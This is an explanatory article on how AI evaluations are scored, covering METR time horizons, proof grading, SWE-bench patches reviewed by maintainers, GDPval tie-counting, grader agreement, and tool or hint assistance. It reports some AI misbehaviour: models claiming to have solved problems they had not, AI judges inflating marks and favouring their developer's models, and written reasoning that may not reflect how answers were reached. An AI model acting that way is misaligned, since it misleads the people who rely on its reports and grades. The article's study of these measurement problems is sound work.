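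Another objection is that the training runs were too short or too narrow. Later in 2025, Nvidia researchers reported in a paper on a method called ProRL that longer training on more varied tasks produced models that could solve some problems their base model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for training that uses a curriculum of problems.

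Zero successes don't prove that an ability is absent, though. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1%. The 2025 results are good evidence that a higher pass@1 need not mean a wider range of solvable problems, but they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do. The distinction may not matter much to someone using the model, because training that raises the chance of a solution from one in a thousand to one in two is useful either way.

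### How METR's time horizon works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reports performance as a length of time. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how long an agent can run, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

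METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. An agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In a simple form of the curve,

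chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b), so it is always shorter, and much shorter if the curve is shallow.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time that METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.81, which gives the other rows of this table.

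| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

Every row describes the same model. Someone with a way to check its work could reasonably give it tasks of several hours, while someone who needed it to be right 99 times in 100 could barely use it. The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

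A model with a 50% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so it resembled model A more than model B. Judging by those runs, more attempts would raise its pass@k on these tasks to about two-thirds at most, and its pass^k would not fall much below one-third.

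### The latest horizons and their limits

By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of them were guesses. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in the version that METR (2026) introduced in January had measured human times. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

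*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 20 update, which uses much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled a little less than twice a year. In January, Cotra predicted that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40 hours.

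Most of the human times in the new suite are still estimates, which affects the horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail.

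Doubling a time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible curve on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

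Most of METR's own caveats are about what kind of work its tasks represent. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can mark most of the answers. The people METR timed were new to each project, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knew the code would often be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored lower when people reviewed the quality of the agents' code than when automatic tests marked it.

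In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", Faisal reports, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to tell how quickly models are improving at them.

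Companies' internal figures suggest much shorter time horizons than METR's chart, at least at 80% reliability. OpenAI published data on its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). Its agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). But Naam (2026) put the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

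The two OpenAI figures are consistent, and together they imply a 50% horizon roughly ten times the 80% one. The ratio for GPT-5 on METR's tasks is five or six, so the curve of success rate against task length is shallower for real work. Naam's comparison is weakened by the fact that the longer estimates came from a general capability index, not from running those models on METR's tasks. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

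Impossible tasks would reduce the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length can't be done. A model would then have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. On GPT-5's curve, that would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, and the 50% horizon from 137 minutes to 88. The internal figures are still a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, and Naam is right that more companies should publish such data.

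### Who wins at two hours and at thirty-two

The time limit can also decide whether people or AI score higher. METR's RE-Bench, published in 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven machine learning research problems, such as making a program run faster. Scores depended on the quality of the solution, so both sides could keep improving their work. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

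| Time for each problem | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were slightly ahead |
| 32 hours in total, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents produced and tested ideas much faster than people, but gained less from extra time. In the last row, the 32 hours covered separate attempts and only the best one counted, so the comparison resembles pass@k as much as a longer deadline. An expert's day and an agent's day also have very different prices, so giving both the same number of hours doesn't equalize cost.

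The agents in that study are now several generations old. METR has since added RE-Bench to its time-horizon suite. A time horizon of one working week is about five times as long as one of the experts' attempts. METR's more recent tests use harder problems. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on work whose results are easy to verify, largely because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on that task. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

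A time limit can also be used to compare how much different models help people. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Unlike METR's trials with software developers, the pilot had no group without AI, so it measures what the newer model adds over the older one. The speed-up is for reaching that particular result and could differ for a better or worse one.

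### Reliability and cost

Pass^k captures only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues measured four parts. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with small changes, such as a reworded request. Predictability is how well the agent's confidence indicates when it will fail, and safety includes how much harm its failures do. They used τ-bench as one of their tests because its long conversations give errors time to build up. Across the models they tested, reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

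These measures need to be reported alongside accuracy, because an agent that fails every task is perfectly consistent, and so is model A. But they help a buyer choose between two agents that both succeed 80% of the time when one fails on the same recognisable tasks every week and the other fails at random and occasionally deletes a customer's account.

METR is more optimistic about the trend. Its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher reliability levels. If so, requiring higher reliability mostly delays when models reach a given horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or nine months at the latest rate. The gap between 50% and 99% would take more than two years to close. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape and that work inside companies follows the same trend. But Naam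 found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

More attempts can sometimes make a system more reliable, so a score should be reported with its cost. Suppose each attempt by A or B costs a dollar, and a perfect checker stops B at its first success. B then costs $2.50 per solved task on average and eventually solves everything. A costs $2 per solved task if it tries each task once, but it will never solve the other half of the tasks, however many attempts it gets. A table that showed only pass@10 would hide the fact that B needed several attempts, while pass@1 alone would hide how many more tasks B could solve for a little more money.

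The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it charged two and a half times as much per token as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra used only a third as many tokens on the Coding Agent Index, a set of programming tests by Artificial Analysis, so the two cost about the same to run, and Astra scored two points higher. It also matched Claude Fable 5's score at less than half the cost per task. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, Astra scored the same as Sol but cost more to run, even though it used fewer tokens. These costs can add up, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents.

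## Right answers and sound reasoning

Whatever the number of attempts or the time limit, someone has to decide whether to judge an attempt by its final answer, the written argument for that answer, or how useful the whole product is to the person who asked for it.

A right answer can rest on faulty reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same trick fails on almost every other fraction. Conversely, an engineer who chooses the right equations for a beam can still get the wrong load by making a mistake in the last multiplication. And a correct, well-reasoned report may be no use to a client who needed a spreadsheet. The answer may be all that matters if nobody will reuse the method, but anyone who wants to apply it to new cases needs to know that the reasoning is sound.

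### From final answers to proofs

Most mathematics benchmarks use a program to compare the model's final answer with a stored one. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) suits this well because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. By early 2025, the best models did about as well as top human competitors on such contests. The next contest up, the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), asks for proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether the models could also justify their answers.

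Testing began within hours of the 2025 problems' release, so that they couldn't be in the models' training data. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. Four judges with olympiad experience wrote a marking scheme, and two of them independently marked every solution out of seven, with partial credit. The best of the eleven models eventually tested, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, and seven models averaged 2 or less.

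Problem 5 shows how the two kinds of marking differ. The task is to find every k for which the sum of the kth powers of C(n,0), C(n,1), ..., C(n,n), divided by n + 1, is a whole number for every n. The answer is every even k. Proving that k must be even takes one line, because with n = 2 the result is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only if k is even. The hard part is showing that every even k works for every n. A model that guessed the pattern from a few small cases would get full marks in a final-answer contest, but under the judges' marking no model averaged more than 0.3 out of 7 on this problem.

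Petrov and colleagues often saw models assert a general rule after checking only small cases. They also saw the model QwQ work out that all even numbers qualify on Problem 5, then give 2 as its final answer. They blame training that rewards a single boxed answer. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

The result was soon out of date as an assessment of AI. Four months later, AI models achieved gold-standard scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires proofs. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 100% on that year's AIME, so final answers at that level no longer distinguish the best models from one another. LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42 for the model MiniMax M3. The software company Cline reported that a DeepSeek model had reached the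 gold standard (a cutoff of 29) on the 2026 international problems for 12 cents. Cline's graders didn't know which model had written each proof. Its *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* sensibly warns that scores on six problems can change with small differences in prompts or retries.

The marking has also changed. Two AI models marked the USAMO 2026 proofs against a scheme written by human experts, and the lower mark counted. The score of 36 is therefore not directly comparable with the 12.6 that human judges gave in 2025, but the improvement is far too large for the change in marking alone to explain.

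Harder tests now use research mathematics, where there is no marking scheme. First Proof, a test run by a group of leading mathematicians, paid experts to spend two days at Harvard reviewing AI solutions to research problems. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the experts counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, which is the standard many journals use. Some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain. The article concluded that the models were useful but deeply flawed research assistants. That conclusion describes the models in that round, and the field has moved quickly since.

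### What a machine-checked proof changes

In the programming language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. If a proof passes, nobody has to spend days refereeing it, and two graders can't disagree about whether a gap is serious. Lean is also close to the perfect checker that makes many attempts at one problem worthwhile. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that an internal version of the model found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how large a network must be before some kind of order is certain to appear in it, and that the proof later passed a check in Lean.

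Lean has drawbacks as a way to measure ability. It is an extreme form of all-or-nothing marking, and Petrov and colleagues consider it too harsh on reasoning that is mostly correct. A model also has to be able to write Lean, which is a different skill from arguing in English.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO is about a property that holds for *every* odd number above some limit. If someone mistakenly wrote "some odd number" in the Lean version, Lean would accept a valid proof of a much easier claim. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting or whether its proof would help a mathematician understand the subject.

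### Clinical reasoning

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. Researchers either mark the diagnosis or use a points scheme to mark the reasoning behind it, and the two methods can give different impressions. In 2024, Cabral and colleagues compared GPT-4 with hospital doctors on a score for how well a case write-up documents its reasoning. GPT-4 scored higher than the doctors and was about as accurate, but it made more reasoning errors than the doctors in training did. These results are compatible because a write-up can earn documentation points by listing the findings, naming the alternatives and justifying its choice, yet still draw a false inference.

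GPT-4 is now several generations old. In 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a larger comparison in Science, involving OpenAI's o1 (also now superseded) and more than 100 physicians. They used several measures. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in Nature Medicine, gives three of the results in an accompanying table.

| Measure | Doctors | o1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
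| Management reasoning (what to do for the patient) | 34% | 89% | 55 points |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 97% | 23 points |
| Exact or near-exact diagnosis in real emergency cases | 55.3% | 67.1% | 12 points |

The AI's lead is more than four times as large in the top row as in the bottom one. Part of the reason may be that schemes for marking reasoning tend to give points for each relevant thing an answer mentions. Models write at length, while a doctor who thinks of something but doesn't write it down loses the point. But the rows also involve different cases, so the difference can't be attributed to scoring alone. The emergency result comes from only 76 cases, so the margin of error on its 12-point gap could be as much as 15 points. In all three rows, the AI worked alone and from text.

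Scoring only the diagnosis can hide weak investigation. In a 2026 Nature study, also covered in the table, Ferber and colleagues ran GPT-4o and o1-preview through simulated emergency visits based on real hospital records. The AI made the right diagnosis in 87.8% of cases and the doctors in 78.1%, but the AI requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures and the doctors 38.3%. Both often reached the right diagnosis without some of the procedures they counted as relevant, and those omissions might matter a great deal for another patient with similar symptoms.

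Advice can also be harmful in ways that neither a diagnosis score nor a reasoning score measures. In the NOHARM benchmark, specialists rated thousands of possible actions in 100 real consultation cases. Across 31 models, up to 22.2% of cases involved recommendations that could cause severe harm, and a model's scores on medical knowledge tests predicted its safety only moderately well.

### Code that passes its tests

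SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch to fix it. The model succeeds if its patch passes all of a set of automated tests that it hasn't seen. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, also want patches that others can read, that follow the project's conventions and that leave unrelated code alone.

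In August 2025, METR compared tests with human review on 18 tasks, using one model. Its own staff reviewed the patches, and the agent did worse under their review than under the tests. For METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

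The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches the second time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate got an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their adjusted scores averaged 24 points below the test scores. Without the adjustment the gap was 35 points, so correcting for the maintainers' own inconsistency narrowed it by 11 points.

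Some rejected patches were only untidy, but others broke something else or failed to fix the problem, despite passing the tests. The models, which ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are all now old. Much of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. METR also found that scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, but the evidence for this is weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

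METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. The agents had one try and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. The fair conclusion is only that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified didn't mean an agent could close 60% of a project's open issues unattended.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the original SWE-bench had tests so specific that they could reject correct fixes. A later OpenAI post, *Separating signal from noise*, explains that this happens because developers write tests to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution. The error was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

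*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that tries to score mergeability directly. It has 150 tasks, which maintainers wrote for the coding-agent company Cognition. For each task, the maintainer lists "blockers", faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any blocker scores zero, and a patch with none gets a weighted score for its quality. The benchmark also checks the tests that the agent writes by running them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail.

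One task is to write a new function that prints every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The program's output was correct, so no ordinary test of it would have caught the problem. The maintainer still counted this as a blocker, because if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the first line of a warning would go to a different place from the rest.

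In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The first two figures imply roughly 87% on the easiest 50, so conclusions about whether AI can write mergeable code depended heavily on the subset. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page lists a version 2.0 with 132 tasks.

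### Office work and the treatment of ties

Most office work has no answer key and no test to run. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, experts instead choose which of two pieces of work they prefer. The 1,320 tasks came from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. A task might call for a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's work without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in that first round, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons.

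OpenAI counts ties as full successes in its headline figure, although a tie is half a success at most. It published GPT-5.2's scores under other ways of counting ties at the bottom of the model's launch post.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No ties allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

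GPT-5.2 Thinking improved on GPT-5 by 32 points if ties are counted along with wins (first row), but by 14 if only wins are counted (second row). Ties made up only about 3% of GPT-5's comparisons but 21% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's, so the way of counting changes the apparent speed of progress as well as the level. The Pro version's advantage over Thinking is 3 points in the first row and 10 in the second. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.2 performed at or above expert level is reasonably well supported, since GPT-5.2 Thinking won 49.8% of comparisons and lost only 29.1%. It would be false to say that it beats professionals 71% of the time, because that figure includes ties.

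Whether ties ought to count depends on the use. A company that would be happy with ordinary professional work can treat a tie as a success. The cost of checking also matters. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the time an expert would need to have the model try a task once, review the result and redo the work if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

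where w is the share of results that are good enough. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as an expert by itself, but only 1.12 times as fast under this formula. Taking the 11-fold speed advantage that OpenAI gave for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 1.5 if ties are good enough and 1.2 if only wins are. These are calculations and not measurements of people at work, and they leave out the cost of a disastrous mistake that gets past the reviewer.

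Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work most often rated it "acceptable but subpar". They rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported GDPval win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In September, it left GDPval out of its launch materials for GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* called the omission odd because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work.

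Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark with more recent models. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with a rating of 1866, but its lead over Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) was well within the margin of error. These are Elo ratings, which come from chess and estimate strength from wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, a rating of 1866 means that Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1600. Because the ratings compare models only with each other, a higher rating than last year's doesn't by itself show how AI compares with professionals.

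### How far graders agree

Everything except the automatic checks depends on someone's judgement, and graders disagree more than a single published score suggests.

| Task | Agreement between experts | Agreement of AI graders with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs, marked 0 to 7 | Same mark 58% of the time, within one point 85%; kappa 0.76 | Kappa below 0.70 with a marking scheme, at most 0.53 without |
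| GDPval comparisons | 71% | 66% for OpenAI's automated grader |

The proof figures come from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* by Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), who planted errors in correct USAMO solutions to make 48 test cases. Their kappa measures agreement between markers, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It squares the difference between two marks, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. The experts' kappa of 0.76 means their squared differences came to 24% of what chance would produce.

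Some AI graders also scored proofs far too high, Gemini 3 Pro by an average of 1.35 points per proof and Kimi K2.5 by 2.24. Majority voting over 16 attempts improved agreement only slightly. The newest models may well grade better.

Generous marking can change rankings as well as scores. Petrov and colleagues had three models re-mark the proofs using the same scheme as the human judges. These are some of the totals out of 42.

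| Author of the proofs | Human judges | o4-mini as judge | o3-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 12.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 11.1 | 19.5 | 17.1 |

When o3-mini judged its own work, it gave about 22 times the human mark. It also ranked QwQ first among all eleven models. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the human ones, but Petrov and colleagues found that it favoured OpenAI's models, giving their proofs 41% more points. Anyone who uses an AI judge should therefore check its marks against human marks on the same kind of work, and preferably not use it to mark its own developer's models.

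The 71% agreement rate between experts in *GDPval* is lower than it sounds, because if each comparison had only two outcomes, two graders who tossed coins would agree half the time. Suppose that one piece of work is always better than the other, and that graders make independent mistakes at the same rate. Agreement of 71% would then mean that each grader is right about 82% of the time. A model that was better than the professional on every task would win only 82% of comparisons, and a win rate of 61% would correspond to being better on 67% of tasks. Adding more graders would make the average win rate less noisy, but it would still be too close to 50%. Much of the disagreement may be a matter of taste, though, in which case those comparisons have no right answer.

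Experts may also share a bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* noted that Claude Opus 4.1 did much better on slides and spreadsheets than on plain text, and suggested that graders were responding to layout. The paper offers some support for this, since instructions that included checking formatting and avoiding wordiness raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points. A client might reasonably prefer the better-looking slides too, but a reader who takes the win rate as a measure of professional knowledge will be misled.

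AI judges on *GDPval* are cheaper than people and not obviously much worse, although the evidence is limited. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as its judge and found that the model agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the margin of error is about ±16 points.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Many models write a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before giving the answer. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, because the model could reach it one way and describe a different way. In that case, a high score for reasoning would show only that the explanation was good.

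How a model arrived at a proof hardly matters, because the proof's validity depends only on the argument on the page. Petrov and colleagues gave their judges only the finished solutions. How the model reached its answer matters more when a grader uses its explanation to predict what the model will do next, as a hospital would if it trusted a system because its case notes were well reasoned.

One way to test whether a right answer rests on sound reasoning is to change the facts and see whether the answer changes. SCT-Bench, one of the medical benchmarks covered in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, has 750 questions that do this. Each describes a patient and adds a new piece of information, and the system must judge how much more or less likely a diagnosis or treatment has become. Responses are scored against the spread of answers from a panel of experts, which allows for disagreement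 among them. A system can do very well on multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge and still do badly on SCT-Bench.

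## Tools, hints and human guidance given to the AI

An AI may have had help even when its answer is right and its reasoning is sound. It may have looked something up, run a program or followed a hint, or a person may have picked its best attempt. Each kind of help changes what the score measures.

| Help given to the AI | What the score then measures |
|---|---|
| None (the bare model) | What the model can recall and work out |
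| Search or code tools | How well it finds and computes things, as well as how well it reasons |
| A tuned scaffold | The model combined with its developers' engineering |
| Hints or subtasks | How well it carries out a plan that someone else made |
| Correction when it gets stuck | How far it gets with an expert on call |
| A person choosing among its outputs | Its best attempts, and the person's ability to recognise them |
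| Joint work | What the person and the AI can do together |

A model with tools or a scaffold still counts as AI alone, but hints, corrections or selection make it guided AI. Joint work can count as either guided AI or human with AI.

When a person chooses among an AI's answers, the help is easy to overlook because the person adds nothing to the answer. Suppose a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts. If it makes four independent attempts, there is a 76% chance that at least one is right. If an expert picks a right answer in 90% of the cases where there is one, the score is 68%, more than double the model's score with one attempt.

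Human corrections can also hide failures. With a system like the one in *MechMath Agent Team*, one reported success could include several dead ends that a mathematician helped the agent out of, so a report should include how often someone intervened.

When a person and an AI work together, there may be no separate AI performance to score. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a system in which a mathematician works from a flowchart of a proof and points to any step. AI agents then suggest strategies for that step, break it down, prove it and write it in Lean. Some tests, such as CentaurEval's condition with minimal human intervention, fall between joint work and unaided AI work.

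### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, one of its earlier 2026 models, on them, the model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online digest of the model's documentation. Tools reduced the shortfall from a perfect score by a bit less than a fifth.

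In the "with tools" setting, the model could search the web, open pages and run code. It could also use up to three million tokens, condensing its work so far every 50,000 tokens. Some of the 7.9-point gain may have come from this long working session rather than from search or code.

A model with web access may also find the exam's answers online. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the transcripts for signs of copying, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. A score with tools therefore depends partly on how well the blocklist and transcript checks work, but these matter little for a model without web access.

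In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% with tools for Fable 5.2. That is 17.4 points above Mythos Preview's score without tools (56.8%), but only 9.5 points above its score with tools. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.0% without tools, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. The 15-point difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 can't be read as progress between the two versions, because it includes whatever the tools contributed. Even when all the scores are with tools, the trend is only reliable if the tools, the token limits and the blocking stayed about the same.

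Scaffolds can make a much larger difference than this. On GDP.pdf, a test with 100 prompts about real-world PDF documents, Fable 5 passed 29.8% without tools, against 24.9% for GPT-5.5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that an internal scaffold raised Fable 5's result to 72.7%, and Python tools raised it to 87.6%. If the marking was equally strict each time, the gain from the scaffold was about nine times Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5. A company choosing a model for this kind of work would learn little from the scores without tools, since it would presumably give either model some tools.

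Some scores include help from another model. When Fable 5's safeguards make it refuse a question, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. With this arrangement, Fable 5 came first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* found that its standing dropped significantly where testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. The combined score is the relevant one for a customer who gets both models, but it doesn't measure Fable 5 alone.

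### Subtask hints in Cybench

Cybench, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is the standard example of scoring an AI both with and without hints. It has 40 tasks from hacking contests, in which an agent must break into a system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In the unguided version, the agent gets only the task. In the subtask-guided version, it also gets a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. The guided score still counts only whether the agent finds the flag, but a further score gives partial credit for the intermediate questions.

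Three of the models from 2024, all long out of date, show how much the choice mattered.

| | Unguided | Subtask-guided | Share of subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |

A different model leads in each column. With only 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved two more tasks than GPT-4o without guidance and one fewer with it. Those gaps are too small to show which model was better in either setting. It also isn't clear that guidance made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse, since its score dropped by only one task.

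There is still good reason to expect guidance to change rankings. Suppose one model finds a workable plan for half of all tasks and can carry out 40% of plans, while another finds a plan for only a fifth of tasks but can carry out 80% of plans. Without guidance, the first model solves 20% of tasks and the second solves 16%. If the evaluator supplies the plans, the first solves 40% and the second solves 80%. The unguided score better indicates what an attacker with no expertise could do with the model, while the guided score is closer to what the model might do for someone who already knows where to look.

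Later reports on Cybench have mostly given only the unguided score, often over repeated attempts. By early 2026 the best models were solving nearly all the tasks unguided, so hints could add very little. Guided scores are most informative when unguided scores are close to zero, because they can show that a model is missing only one part of a skill.

### Levels of autonomy

A mathematical discovery happens once, so researchers cannot compare repeated runs with and without hints. Instead, they usually describe how much people were involved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains that this matters because, as long as people supervised a discovery, a sceptic can maintain that those people made it and used the AI as a tool.

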